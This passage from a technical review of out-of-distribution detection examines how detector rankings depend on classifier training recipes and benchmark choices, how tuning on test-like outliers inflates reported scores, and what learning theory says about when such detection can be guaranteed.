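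These shares depend on which datasets and networks Krumpl and colleagues included. The classifier–detector interaction rises to about a third without the near-OOD datasets, on which most detectors struggle, and falls to 16.5% without the far-OOD datasets. Some of the adversarially trained networks label little more than half of the ID images correctly, and few people would deploy them as ordinary classifiers. A collection limited to conventional networks might well show a weaker interaction.

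### Does a more accurate classifier help?

Several earlier studies found that more accurate classifiers also detect outliers better. Krumpl and colleagues found that this holds only up to the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, which labels 76.2% of ImageNet test images correctly. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 up to that level and −0.08 above it.

The rise comes mainly from the adversarially trained networks. The least accurate of them, with 54.6% accuracy, had an average AUROC of about 71% across all detectors and outlier datasets. The most accurate network in the study, at 80.9%, averaged only 74.3%. It came from a recent training recipe in TorchVision, a widely used software library.

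However, a correlation of −0.08 is very weak, and some improvements in accuracy did not harm detection. AugMix, which trains on blends of distorted copies of each image, raised accuracy to 77.6% and had one of the highest average AUROCs, at 89.7%. Among networks more accurate than the original, the training recipe predicts detection performance better than accuracy does.

Part of the link between accuracy and detection follows from the way AUROC combines ID images. Krumpl and colleagues scored correctly and incorrectly labelled ID images separately, with these average AUROCs:

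| Detector | Correctly labelled ID vs outliers | Mislabelled ID vs outliers | Correctly labelled vs mislabelled ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.7% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| Nearest-neighbour | 89.1% | 84.0% | 63.2% |
| GRAM | 89.7% | 89.7% | 50.0% |

GRAM measures how features vary together at many depths of the network and compares the result with the training data. It treats mislabelled images like any others, which helps it detect outliers but makes it useless for catching errors on known classes. MSP often gives mislabelled ID images low scores like those it gives outliers. It still separates these images from outliers better than chance, so it does more than detect errors.

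For a classifier with accuracy a, the overall AUROC is a weighted average of the first two columns:

AUROC = a × AUROC_correct + (1 − a) × AUROC_mislabelled

At 76% accuracy, this gives MSP about 85% and the nearest-neighbour detector about 88%. If accuracy rose while the figures in the table stayed the same, MSP would catch up at 91% accuracy and lead beyond that, without separating either group from the outliers any better. In practice, training changes those figures too. Two common training techniques, MixUp and CutMix, nearly eliminate the gap between correctly labelled and mislabelled images.

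### Why activation shaping suits one training recipe

MixUp and CutMix also show why some detectors work well with only certain classifiers. MixUp blends two training images and asks the network to predict both labels in proportion. CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another. The recent TorchVision recipe uses both, along with label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less than fully confident. Krumpl and colleagues compared these recipes using iNaturalist plants as outliers:

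| Training | ID accuracy | FPR95, MaxLogit | FPR95, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2% | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| Recent TorchVision recipe | 80.9% | 77.5% | 88.6% |

(These figures presumably use the OOD-positive version of FPR95, because the team ran its tests in OpenOOD's code.)

With the newer recipes, ReAct goes from far better than MaxLogit to clearly worse, close to the 95% expected from guessing. ReAct relies on a pattern in the original ResNet-50, where ID images produce fairly even activations and outliers produce lower ones with occasional spikes, which ReAct caps. The newer recipes compress the features. In the TorchVision network, the share of activations close to zero is more than a hundred times as high as in the original, and this pattern has largely disappeared.

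Outdated settings are an unlikely explanation, because Krumpl and colleagues retuned the cap for each network. The evidence for the mechanism is still indirect, since it rests on comparing four finished networks. The mechanism does fit the behaviour of detectors that do not depend on the size of individual activations. Compared with the original network, GRAM lost an average of 1.7 points of AUROC across the collection, and fDBD, which uses the distance to the classifier's decision boundaries, lost 2.2.

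A smaller test with four vision transformers gave similar results. Nearest-neighbour and GRAM still performed fairly well, and activation shaping did much worse. ASH, SCALE and ReAct performed at or near their best on the original ResNet-50, the network researchers have usually used to develop and compare such methods.

### Rankings without a classifier

Rankings can be unstable even when there is no classifier. Anomaly detection algorithms look for unusual records, such as fraudulent payments, directly in a table of data. In *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think*, Klüttermann, Rutinowski and colleagues (2026) compared seven such algorithms using a collection of 690 datasets. They varied the metric, the algorithms' settings, the random seed and the choice of datasets, usually drawing 100 at a time.

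Five of the seven algorithms came first in more than 10% of the 1,016 benchmark set-ups. For each of these five, trying at most eight random set-ups was enough to find one in which it came first. Of the other two algorithms, one came first once and the other never did.

An algorithm's rank typically varied by about 0.34 places between set-ups, which is more than a fifth of the gap between the best average rank (3.37) and the worst (4.88). The choice of settings and the number of datasets caused most of the variation, while random seeds hardly mattered. This is compatible with Kirchheim and colleagues' findings, because averaging over 100 datasets smooths out the effect of the seed, and a new class split is more like a new dataset than a new seed.

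Klüttermann and colleagues recommend using at least 200 datasets, which reduces the variation in rank to about 0.2 places. This recommendation does not carry over directly to outlier detection, where each new ID dataset needs a trained classifier, which adds its own variation. But OpenOOD's main ImageNet benchmark has only one ID dataset and five outlier datasets, so small differences in rank on it are unlikely to be reliable.

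### What a mean rank can hide

Studies with many tests often summarise each detector by its average rank. In the experiment with 56 networks, SCALE had the best average rank, 5.2 out of 21 (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 6.2), and GRAM averaged 6.5 (5.8 to 7.2). These intervals describe the uncertainty in the average, and ranks on individual networks vary much more. If they are ordinary confidence intervals for a mean, the standard deviation across networks was about 4 places for SCALE and about 2.6 for GRAM. An engineer with an unusual classifier might reasonably prefer GRAM because its rank appears to vary less.

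Wang and Xiao's results contain a clearer case. They compared up to 18 detectors on the near-OOD and far-OOD groups of four OpenOOD benchmarks. CTM scores an input by the angle between its feature vector and the closest class average, and CADRef compares an input's features with those typical of each class. The AUROC ranks were:

| Benchmark and outlier group | SCALE | CTM | CADRef |
|---|---|---|---|
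| CIFAR-10, near | 14 | 2 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, far | 14 | 4 | 7 |
| CIFAR-100, near | 4 | 10 | 13 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| ImageNet-200, near | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| ImageNet-200, far | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| ImageNet-1K, near | 1 | 12 | 2 |
| ImageNet-1K, far | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Mean | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

SCALE and CTM tie overall, but CTM ranks better on the CIFAR benchmarks (mean rank 4.75, against 10.0 for SCALE) and SCALE ranks better on the ImageNet benchmarks (2.0, against 7.25 for CTM). Their overall order therefore depends on how many benchmarks of each kind the comparison includes.

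Ranks also don't show how large the differences are. CADRef ranks 13th on CIFAR-100 near-OOD but is only 1.7 points of AUROC behind the winner. SCALE ranks 14th on CIFAR-10 near-OOD and is 8 points behind the winner and 5.5 points behind plain MSP.

Even so, the rankings are far from random. CADRef came first or second on five of the eight tests. Some orders also stay the same when the network changes. Wang and Xiao tested SCALE, CADRef, CTM, MSP and LogitGap, a detector that uses the logits, on a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121, both trained on ImageNet-1K. With both networks, the order on near-OOD data was SCALE, CADRef, LogitGap, MSP, CTM, and the order on far-OOD data was SCALE, CADRef, CTM, LogitGap, MSP.

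Krumpl and colleagues likewise advise that the leading methods on established benchmarks are usually reliable for classifiers trained in the standard way. For networks trained with strong regularisation, such as MixUp or label smoothing, they recommend either using detectors based on distances or feature statistics, or running a separate test on the network. An engineer can't tell which advice applies from the network's name alone, because TorchVision distributes both the original ResNet-50 and a version trained with its recent recipe. ReAct's FPR95 is 17% with one and 89% with the other.

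## How much of a reported gain comes from having seen the outliers?

Most detectors have settings that researchers must choose before the test, often by trying the detector on outliers. If those outliers resemble the ones in the test, the published score may be better than the detector would achieve on other kinds of outliers.

### How outliers get into a detector

For each test of ODIN, Liang and colleagues tried 210 combinations of temperature and pixel shift on 1,000 images from the same outlier dataset and kept the one with the lowest FPR95. They also tuned on one dataset and tested on another. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, six of the seven tuning datasets gave identical results. Tuning on the seventh, cropped LSUN scenes, roughly doubled FPR95 on three of the other datasets, for example from 6.3% to 12.6% on iSUN, another set of scenes. Liang and colleagues concluded that the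 choice of tuning data appears unimportant, which is true of most of these pairs but not all.

The Mahalanobis detector has more to fit, because its full version adds up distances measured at many layers of the network, with a separate weight for each layer. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* fits these weights by logistic regression on ID images and images from the outlier dataset used in the test. The paper also reports results with the weights fitted on adversarial images instead of the real outliers. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, with house numbers as outliers, AUROC fell from 98.4% to 84.4%. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with TinyImageNet as outliers, it hardly changed (99.5% to 99.0%). The larger drop may have occurred partly because the weights were no longer fitted on house numbers, and partly because adversarial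 images are a poor substitute for outliers in general.

Both practices continue. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) fits the layer weights on adversarial images. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) tests detectors on medical images with artefacts such as ink marks and picks the best setting separately for each type of artefact, which nobody could do for an artefact they had not yet seen.

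In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues apply a stricter rule and set aside validation outliers whose classes do not appear in the test. The validation set contains 1,000 TinyImageNet images from 20 classes for the CIFAR benchmarks and 1,763 OpenImage-O images for the ImageNet benchmarks. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) also uses validation outliers with separate classes and describes its final results as "strictly unbiased". That description is too strong for OpenOOD's split, because TinyImageNet and OpenImage-O are also test datasets, so some test images come from the same source as the validation images.

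Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, found that the ranking of detectors can change with the dataset used for tuning. They propose a tuning method that needs no outside outliers. They withhold some of the in-distribution classes, train a new network on the rest, and tune the detector to flag the withheld classes. They repeat this with several random choices of classes, then apply the chosen settings to the original network.

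They compared this with OpenOOD's tuning for five detectors on the two ImageNet benchmarks. Tuning on withheld classes gave higher near-OOD AUROC in eight of ten comparisons and lower far-OOD AUROC in all ten, by at most 3.4 points. This would be expected if tuning favours outliers like those used for it, since withheld ImageNet classes resemble near-OOD data, while OpenImage-O, which OpenOOD uses for tuning, belongs to the far-OOD group.

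Outliers can also enter during training. Outlier Exposure trains the classifier to spread its probabilities evenly over the known classes when it receives an outlier. In tests by Zhang and colleagues on CIFAR-100, it beat MSP, applied to a classifier trained without outliers, by about 8 points of AUROC on near-OOD data but less than 4 on far-OOD data. Its training outliers covered 597 ImageNet classes, none of which appear in the test data. But one of the two near-OOD datasets, TinyImageNet, also comes from ImageNet, so the shared source may explain part of the larger near-OOD gain.

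### Two ways of holding data back

Suppose a radar team collects 500 images of buses at one airfield to use as outliers, fits a detector on 250 of them, and tests it on the other 250. A good result would show that the detector had done more than memorise particular images. But it might have learned to recognise buses, or even the airfield, which would not help much with an unknown tank in a forest.

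Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured how much this matters. They split the ID test images into halves A and B, and split each outlier dataset into a fitting half and a test half. They then fitted each detector in two ways:

- In the within-dataset protocol, they fitted it on A and the fitting half of the outlier dataset that they would test on.
- In the held-out-dataset protocol, they fitted it on A and the fitting halves of all the other outlier datasets.

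Both versions were tested on B and the same test half. If w(t) and h(t) are the two AUROCs for outlier dataset t, the inflation is the average gap over all the outlier datasets:

inflation = average of w(t) − h(t)

Both versions are fitted on real outliers, and neither is tested on images used to fit it. The gap between them therefore measures the advantage of fitting on outliers from the test dataset.

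Lee and Kang used 11 publicly available ImageNet networks with OpenOOD's five outlier datasets. For CIFAR-100, they trained six network designs three times each and used six outlier datasets. They compared the fitted detectors with VarRatio, a new score that requires no outliers. It uses the distances from an input's feature vector to every class average, after rescaling the features as the Mahalanobis detector does:

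VarRatio = log(variance of the distances) − log(smallest distance)

(Lee and Kang use the opposite sign.) VarRatio is a strong baseline, which matters because a weak one would make every fitted detector look good. It had the highest average AUROC of 11 detectors on both benchmarks, even though four of the others had settings chosen on the test data.

### What remains on a new dataset

The fitted detectors range from one adjustable constant to a small neural network. Some use 13 summary numbers, such as the smallest distance and the energy score, and others use the whole feature vector. A linear fit gives each input number a weight and adds up the results. The table shows average AUROC:

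| What was fitted | ImageNet, within dataset | ImageNet, held-out dataset | CIFAR-100, within dataset | CIFAR-100, held-out dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 89.1% | 89.1% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| One constant | 89.9% | 89.4% | 82.3% | 80.8% |
| Linear fit, 13 summary numbers | 92.1% | 90.2% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| Neural network, 13 summary numbers | 93.4% | 89.8% | 87.6% | 79.8% |
| Linear fit, whole feature vector | 98.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 74.7% |
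| Neural network, whole feature vector | 99.1% | 91.4% | 94.2% | 74.5% |

On ImageNet, the linear fit on the whole feature vector appears to beat VarRatio by 9.8 points, but only 2.5 points of that gain remain on a new outlier dataset. About three quarters of the apparent gain came from having seen the test dataset. On CIFAR-100, an apparent gain of 13.7 points becomes a loss of 6.1, so using VarRatio without fitting anything would have worked better.

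The difference is larger at a fixed threshold. For the same linear fit, FPR95 rises from 5% to 35% on ImageNet and from 26% to 80% on CIFAR-100. The ImageNet detector is still better than VarRatio, which has an FPR95 of 42%, but it misses seven times as many outliers as in the within-dataset test.

Overfitting usually means that a model with too many weights does badly on fresh images from the same source. That can't explain the gap, because the within-dataset test already uses fresh images. Lee and Kang also varied the number of weights from 13 to about 540,000 while keeping the same 13 inputs. Within-dataset AUROC on ImageNet rose from 92.1% to 93.4%, while held-out AUROC fell from 90.2% to 89.8%. Changing the inputs had a much larger effect. Inflation was 1.9 points for a linear fit on the 13 summary numbers and 10.9 points for a linear fit on 13 random combinations of the features, although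 both fits have the same number of weights.

### Sorted and unsorted distances

The 13 summary numbers do not reveal which class an image is close to, whereas the feature vector does. To test whether this matters, Lee and Kang gave a linear fit the full list of distances to the class averages in two forms. The unsorted list always has the classes in the same order, so its first number might be the distance to the average goldfish. The sorted list contains the same numbers from smallest to largest, which hides the class that each one belongs to. (Both lists also included one number for the overall length of the rescaled feature vector.)

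The order of the distances could matter, as a radar example shows. Suppose an unknown excavator is at distance 4 from the D7 bulldozer, 9 from the ZIL131 truck and 12 from the T72 tank. A bus is at distance 9 from the D7, 4 from the ZIL131 and 12 from the T72. Sorting gives 4, 9, 12 for both. With unsorted distances, a detector fitted on excavators can learn that outliers tend to be close to the D7. This rule would work well on other excavators but could fail on buses.

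The results fit this explanation:

| Input to the linear fit | ImageNet, within dataset | ImageNet, held-out dataset | CIFAR-100, within dataset | CIFAR-100, held-out dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted distances | 92.1% | 88.9% | 86.9% | 80.0% |
| Unsorted distances | 98.4% | 90.1% | 93.0% | 76.1% |

Inflation was larger with unsorted distances than with sorted ones on all 17 networks. Both lists contain the same numbers and were fitted the same way, so the difference must come from the information about which class each distance belongs to, which sorting removes. The fit uses that information to identify a particular dataset.

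Sorting reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it, so class identity is not its only source. Less inflation also doesn't always mean a better detector. On ImageNet, the unsorted list still had the higher AUROC on new datasets, but this reversed when Lee and Kang changed how they set the penalty on large weights.

### A length and an angle

Lee and Kang also derive a formula for the inflation of a linear fit. In the rescaled feature space, an arrow of length L runs from the average ID image to the average image of an outlier dataset. The best linear detector for that dataset measures how far an input lies along this arrow. A detector fitted on other datasets instead uses the direction of their average arrow, which is at an angle θ to the first.

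Separation here means the gap between the average ID score and the average outlier score, divided by their common standard deviation. It equals L for the first detector and L cos θ for the second, so the loss from using other datasets is

L − L cos θ = L(1 − cos θ)

For instance, if L = 3 and the angle is 60°, the separation falls from 3 to 1.5. In the earlier normal model with equal spreads, this lowers AUROC from 98% to 86%.

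For the 13 summary numbers on ImageNet, the arrow's average length was 1.61 and the average cosine was 0.89, so the predicted loss was about 0.18, and the measured loss was 0.17. For the 13 random combinations of features, the arrow was a third as long (0.55), but the cosine was 0.40, so the predicted loss was larger, at 0.33, and the measured loss was 0.41. Over 274 combinations of network and input, the predicted and measured losses had a rank correlation of 0.97. The formula assumes a linear score and the same spread for ID images and outliers, so it describes the neural networks only loosely.

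Fitting on more outlier datasets reduces the inflation, because their average arrow better predicts the arrow for a new dataset. With unsorted distances on CIFAR-100, inflation was 25.9 points when the held-out version used one other dataset and 16.8 when it used five. It was still falling at five, so a larger and more varied collection might reduce it further.

### When tuning on outliers is safe

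Lee and Kang tested a detector that multiplies the variance of the class distances by a constant, its only setting, and then subtracts the smallest distance. Choosing the constant separately for each test dataset, as in their table of main results, inflated AUROC by 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.5 on CIFAR-100. When they chose it once, on the dataset that OpenOOD designates for validation, the average inflation was within 0.02 points of zero on both benchmarks.

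This supports OpenOOD's practice for a detector with a single constant, but the evidence is limited. The validation datasets were again OpenImage-O and TinyImageNet, so one test dataset in each benchmark was not really new. The tuned detector scored 89.4% on ImageNet and 80.7% on CIFAR-100, almost the same as VarRatio, so there was also little gain to inflate. ReAct and ASH also have one main setting each, but Lee and Kang did not test them under the two protocols.

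Detectors with more settings probably need more care in choosing the outliers used for tuning. Mondal and colleagues tuned several detectors for CIFAR-100, once on images of random noise and once on withheld classes, then tested them with CIFAR-10 as the outliers. The nearest-neighbour detector, which has one setting, scored 76.2% when tuned on noise and 76.7% when tuned on withheld classes. VRA, which has three settings for suppressing, amplifying and capping activations, scored 61.1% and 77.4%. But the number of settings is not a reliable guide by itself, because ReAct has only one and scored 69.8% and 78.2%.

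Tuning on withheld classes avoids the need for outside outliers, but it doesn't always work. Lee and Kang tuned their single constant this way on CIFAR-100, and the result was worse than VarRatio. The chosen constant also varied by a factor of about ten depending on which classes they withheld.

All the datasets in Lee and Kang's study are photographs, except MNIST's scanned digits. A "new" outlier dataset therefore usually shows different subjects and comes from a different photo collection, but was taken with the same general kind of sensor. The study does not measure how well a detector tuned on photographs works on radar images, or how well one tuned on one radar's outliers works with another radar.

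## Can out-of-distribution detection be learned in theory?

Experiments show how a detector performs on outliers that someone has collected. Learning theorists ask whether training only on ID data can produce a detector with guaranteed performance on other outliers too. The answer depends on which outliers the guarantee has to cover, as a one-dimensional example shows.

### One score, two kinds of outlier

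Suppose every input is a single number, and ID inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An obvious detector score is the density of that distribution, which peaks at 0 and falls away on both sides. If the outliers follow a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation s, then

AUROC = (2/π) arctan(s)

where π is the usual 3.14. For s = 10, most outliers lie far from 0 and AUROC is 94%. For s = 0.1, the outliers crowd around 0, where the score is highest, and AUROC is 6%. Turning the score upside down would fix the second case and ruin the first, and nothing in the ID data indicates which version to use.

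Someone who knew both distributions could use the likelihood ratio, p_in(x) / p_out(x), as the score. Paplhám and colleagues note that no other score can beat it, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933. Accepting a small region of inputs lets in some ID inputs and some outliers. To accept 95% of ID inputs with the fewest outliers, a detector should start with the regions that contain the most ID inputs per outlier, which means accepting inputs in decreasing order of the ratio. The same order is best at every other acceptance level, so the likelihood ratio gives both the best FPR95 and the best AUROC.

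With s = 10, the ratio is highest at 0 and ranks inputs exactly as the density does, while with s = 0.1 it is lowest at 0 and reverses that ranking. Even with the best score, the narrow outliers are harder to detect at a fixed threshold, with an FPR95 of 53% compared with 16% for the wide ones.

The density also depends on the units of measurement. Suppose the power x of a pixel in ID radar images has density e⁻ˣ, so powers near zero get the highest scores. Converting the power to decibels makes the density proportional to x e⁻ˣ, which peaks at x = 1 and is close to zero when x is near zero. The likelihood ratio doesn't change, because the conversion multiplies both densities by the same factor.

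Even a perfect model of the ID data may not be the best detector. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues give an example where ID inputs have mean 0 and outliers have mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. Scoring inputs by the true ID density gives an AUROC of 86%. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left of all the data, gives smaller inputs higher scores and reaches 92%, the best possible. They found a similar effect when they deliberately worsened the Mahalanobis detector's model of ID feature vectors from an ImageNet classifier. The detector became better at detecting the outliers in ImageNet-OOD.

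### What would count as learning?

*GradPCA* (2025) proves that for any detector and any ID distribution, there is an outlier distribution on which the detector does no better than guessing. One such distribution takes every outlier from the region that the detector accepts. Theorists therefore ask which restrictions on the outliers would make a guarantee possible.

In ordinary classification, the usual guarantee is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnability. Suppose every tank is brighter on radar than some unknown level, and every truck is dimmer. A program could set its cut-off at the dimmest tank in its training data. It would then misclassify only tanks dimmer than any it had seen. With 300 randomly chosen training vehicles, the chance that such tanks make up more than 1% of all vehicles is below 5%, whatever the distribution of brightness. "Approximately" refers to the 1% error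 allowed, and "probably" refers to the 5% limit on the chance of exceeding it.

A problem is PAC learnable if some algorithm can meet any such pair of targets with enough training data, and the amount needed doesn't depend on how the data are distributed. If none of the rules available to the algorithm is perfect, it only has to come close to the best one.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, adapt this definition, extending a conference paper they published in 2022. Their algorithm receives labelled ID examples and no outliers. It outputs a rule h that either assigns an input to a known class or flags it. Let R_in(h) be the average loss on ID inputs and R_out(h) the average loss on outliers, which in the simplest case is the share accepted. If a share α of all inputs are outliers, the overall risk is

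R_α(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h)

A domain pairs one ID distribution with one outlier distribution. Fang and colleagues call OOD detection learnable for a family of domains if, as the training set grows, some algorithm's expected risk approaches that of the best available rule at a rate that holds for every domain in the family. Because the proportion of outliers, α, is unknown in advance, they mostly study families in which it can take any value, so the same algorithm has to succeed for every α.

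### Why overlap is fatal

The algorithm never sees an outlier, so its output can't depend on how common outliers are. This leads to a condition that any learnable family has to meet. Writing "min" for the lowest value that the available rules can reach or approach, the condition is

min R_α = (1 − α) min R_in + α min R_out

for every α from 0 up to, but not including, 1. In words, it must be possible to do as well as possible on ID inputs and on outliers with the same rule.

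The proof that the condition is necessary starts with a successful algorithm. With enough training data, the algorithm's rule must be nearly optimal when there are no outliers, so its R_in is nearly minimal. It must also be nearly optimal when almost every input is an outlier, so its R_out is nearly minimal too. Its overall risk is then close to the right-hand side of the condition. No rule can do better than the right-hand side, so the two sides must be equal. For a single domain with α unknown, Fang and colleagues prove that the condition is also sufficient.

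The condition fails if ID inputs and outliers overlap. Let ID inputs be spread evenly between 0 and 2, and outliers between 1 and 3. Accepting everything makes R_in zero and flagging everything makes R_out zero, so the right-hand side is zero. But half of each group lies between 1 and 2, where no rule can tell them apart. With equal numbers of ID inputs and outliers, every rule therefore has a risk of at least 25%. It is better to accept inputs between 1 and 2 if outliers are rarer than ID inputs, and to flag them if outliers are more common, but a learner can't tell from the training data which is the case.

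Overlap here means that the same input could come from either source, which is stricter than looking similar. Photographs of a Chihuahua and a wolf never match pixel for pixel, but a low-resolution image of a BTR60 could conceivably be identical to one of a BTR70. Fang and colleagues suggest that some near-OOD tasks involve overlap and leave open when near-OOD detection is feasible.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, point out that this obstacle depends on α being unknown. If the algorithm is given α in advance, it only has to match the best rule for that value, and some families with overlap become learnable, although the best rule still makes mistakes on the overlapping inputs. When a perfect rule exists for every domain, giving the algorithm α doesn't change what can be learned.

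### Without overlap

Because some domains have overlap, OOD detection is not learnable over the family of all domains unless the available rules are so limited that they all flag the same inputs. Even without overlap, it may not be learnable.

Theorists often measure the capacity of a set of rules by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the rules can split into accepted and flagged in every possible way. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension guarantees learnability. Fang and colleagues prove that it does not guarantee learnability for OOD detection over the family of all domains without overlap. Their theorem assumes that at least one rule flags each input, and that there is no limit on how many inputs a rule can accept. A neural network of fixed size generally satisfies both assumptions if its inputs can take infinitely many values.

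They also give several conditions that make learning possible. One is that the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. Digital images meet the first requirement, since a radar image of 64 by 64 pixels with 256 brightness levels has about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ possible forms. A detector that accepted only exact copies of its training images would never accept an outlier, and with enough training images it would stop flagging ID images too. But the general guarantee for such a detector would require about as many training images as there are possible images, so it is useless in practice.

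Another condition applies when there are only finitely many possible ID distributions, as when engineers work with a fixed list of training datasets. If the inputs lie in a bounded region, OOD detection is then learnable if and only if each ID distribution has a rule that comes arbitrarily close to the best possible performance on its ID inputs and, at the same time, on every outlier distribution paired with it. The excess risk can shrink almost as fast as one over the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes about four times as much data.

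A third condition limits how concentrated the data can be. Fang and colleagues fix a region of possible inputs and require an equal mixture of ID inputs and outliers to cover it, with a density that is neither very high nor very low anywhere. Learning then succeeds if a perfect rule exists for every domain and the available rules have limited capacity. This makes sense because the outliers must fill whatever part of the region the ID data leave empty, so a learner can infer from the ID data where the outliers are.

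Finally, there may be a gap between ID inputs and outliers. Fang and colleagues define far-OOD detection as the case where every outlier lies more than some distance τ from every possible ID input. In a closed and bounded input space, the nearest-neighbour detector then approaches the best possible result as the training data grow, provided the known classes can be learned. Benchmarks use "far-OOD" more loosely, for outliers that look very different from ID inputs, without requiring a check that such a gap exists.

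### Rankings instead of thresholds

The 2022 paper covered only risk, which depends on a threshold. The extended version also covers AUROC, which does not depend on the share of outliers. For AUROC, the algorithm must output a score whose expected AUROC approaches the highest that any available score can reach.

The corresponding condition compares different outlier distributions. Take two of them, A and B, paired with the same ID distribution, and mix them in proportions β and 1 − β. A learnable family must satisfy

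β max AUROC(A) + (1 − β) max AUROC(B) = max AUROC(mixture)

As before, the algorithm trains on the same data whichever outliers come later, so a single score has to be nearly the best for both sets of outliers.

The wide and narrow outliers from the first example violate this condition. For each kind alone, the best score has an AUROC of 93.7%. For an equal mixture, the best score ranks numbers of moderate size above those very close to 0 or far from it, and its AUROC is about 92%. A family containing both kinds is therefore not learnable, although this compromise lowers the AUROC by less than two points on average. Finding the compromise also requires knowing about both kinds of outlier.

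Most of the results for risk have a counterpart for AUROC. Learning fails over the family of all domains if two available scores rank two inputs in opposite orders. Wang and Xiao used the same situation to show that no change to a score can help on every dataset pair. Learning can also fail when in-distribution and out-of-distribution data do not overlap. In that case, if there are finitely many possible inputs and the scores are flexible enough to rank any chosen input last, AUROC is learnable if and only if a perfect score is available for every domain.

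Fang and colleagues don't prove an AUROC version of the theorem about finitely many ID distributions, because their AUROC condition compares outlier distributions with each other and doesn't weigh ID inputs against outliers. Their theorems also don't cover FPR95.

### When the sample size can't be fixed in advance

The definition used so far is strict because one sample size must be enough for every domain in the family. Garov and Chaudhuri call this uniform learnability. They also study non-uniform learnability, where the number of examples may depend on the unknown ID distribution. The algorithm determines when to stop drawing examples, but it must eventually stop and meet its target. A radar that always records vehicles on the same runway might need far fewer images than one that records them in forests, and the engineer wouldn't have to know this beforehand.

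The table shows which assumptions are enough. In every row, ID inputs and outliers do not overlap. "Bounded" means all ID inputs lie within a known distance of one another.

| Further assumption | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | Impossible | Impossible |
| A gap wider than τ | Possible | Possible if bounded |
| ID or outlier density changes gradually | Possible | Possible if bounded |
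| ID region is convex, in two or more dimensions | Impossible | Impossible |
| Same, and the ID data have a density | Possible | Impossible, even if bounded |

The third row matters for near-OOD detection because it allows the ID and OOD regions to touch. If the outliers' density is zero wherever ID inputs can occur and changes only gradually, few outliers can lie just outside the ID region, so a detector that accepts small neighbourhoods around the training examples will accept few outliers. If instead the ID density changes gradually, a detector can estimate it and accept only the regions where it is high enough.

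The first row is a stronger negative result than Fang and colleagues' because it holds for rules of unlimited capacity. In the proof, one possible ID distribution is uniform over the interval from 0 to 1. For any number y in the interval, another is uniform except for a tiny gap around y, and the probability missing from the gap goes to a point outside the interval. In that case, all the outliers are exactly at y. If the gap is small enough, the training data will almost certainly look the same in both cases.

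Suppose an algorithm had an expected risk of at most λ in every case:

1. When the outliers are at y, accepting y costs α. The algorithm can therefore accept y with a probability of at most about λ/α.
2. This holds for every y. When the ID distribution is uniform, the algorithm thus accepts at most a share λ/α of ID inputs on average, and flags at least 1 − λ/α.
3. Those false alarms cost (1 − α)(1 − λ/α), which must not exceed λ. Rearranging gives λ ≥ α(1 − α).

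With equal numbers of ID inputs and outliers, no algorithm can guarantee a risk below 25%, however much data it is trained on. If 1% of inputs are outliers, the limit is 0.99%, and a detector that accepts everything already has a risk of 1%. The construction also disproves a conjecture from Fang and colleagues' 2022 paper that OOD detection is learnable if the available rules are learnable in ordinary classification and each domain has a rule that is nearly optimal on both ID inputs and outliers. The rules in this example have a VC dimension of 1, and each domain has a perfect rule.

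### What a gap buys, and what it costs

If the gap is wider than τ, a nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1 works. It accepts an input if a training example lies within distance τ, so it never accepts an outlier. Its only mistakes are false alarms, which an engineer can measure on fresh ID images. If there are too many, collecting more training images will eventually reduce them. Learning can therefore succeed without a sample size fixed in advance.

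If all ID inputs lie within a distance R of each other, Garov and Chaudhuri can also say how many examples are enough. In n dimensions, for a risk of at most ε, they give

N = (M/ε) log(M/ε), where M < (2√n R/τ)ⁿ

M is the number of small cubes needed to cover the region where ID inputs might be. Once the training data include an example from every cube that contains a significant share of ID inputs, few false alarms remain. For R = 10τ and a risk of 5%, the formula gives about 155,000 examples in two dimensions. The limit on M is about 10¹⁸ in ten dimensions and about 10¹³⁶⁰ for a feature vector with 512 entries.

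These numbers are sufficient but may be far more than necessary, especially if real feature vectors occupy only a small part of the space. In the worst case, some exponential growth is unavoidable. Garov and Chaudhuri prove a no-free-lunch theorem by placing ID inputs on 2N points, chosen at random from 3N, and outliers on the other N. The N examples given to an algorithm cover at most half of the ID points, and it can't distinguish the rest from the outliers. If it accepts the points missing from its examples, it misses every outlier, and if it flags them, it flags at least half of the ID inputs. For R = 10τ, a ten-dimensional region has room for nearly ten million points more than τ apart, so even three million examples would not be enough for a guarantee.

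The algorithm also has to know τ, which can't be determined from any amount of ID data. If an engineer assumes too wide a gap, the detector may accept outliers, and if the assumed gap is too narrow, the detector needs many more training images. In practice, choosing τ is the same problem as choosing a threshold for the nearest-neighbour detector.

### From families to sensors

The impossibility theorems show that every algorithm falls short on at least one domain in a given family. Detection may still be easy for a particular radar, which has one ID distribution and meets a limited range of outliers. In Garov and Chaudhuri's proof, the outliers all sit at one point, inside a gap too small to detect from the training data. There is no reason to expect unknown trucks to be distributed that way.

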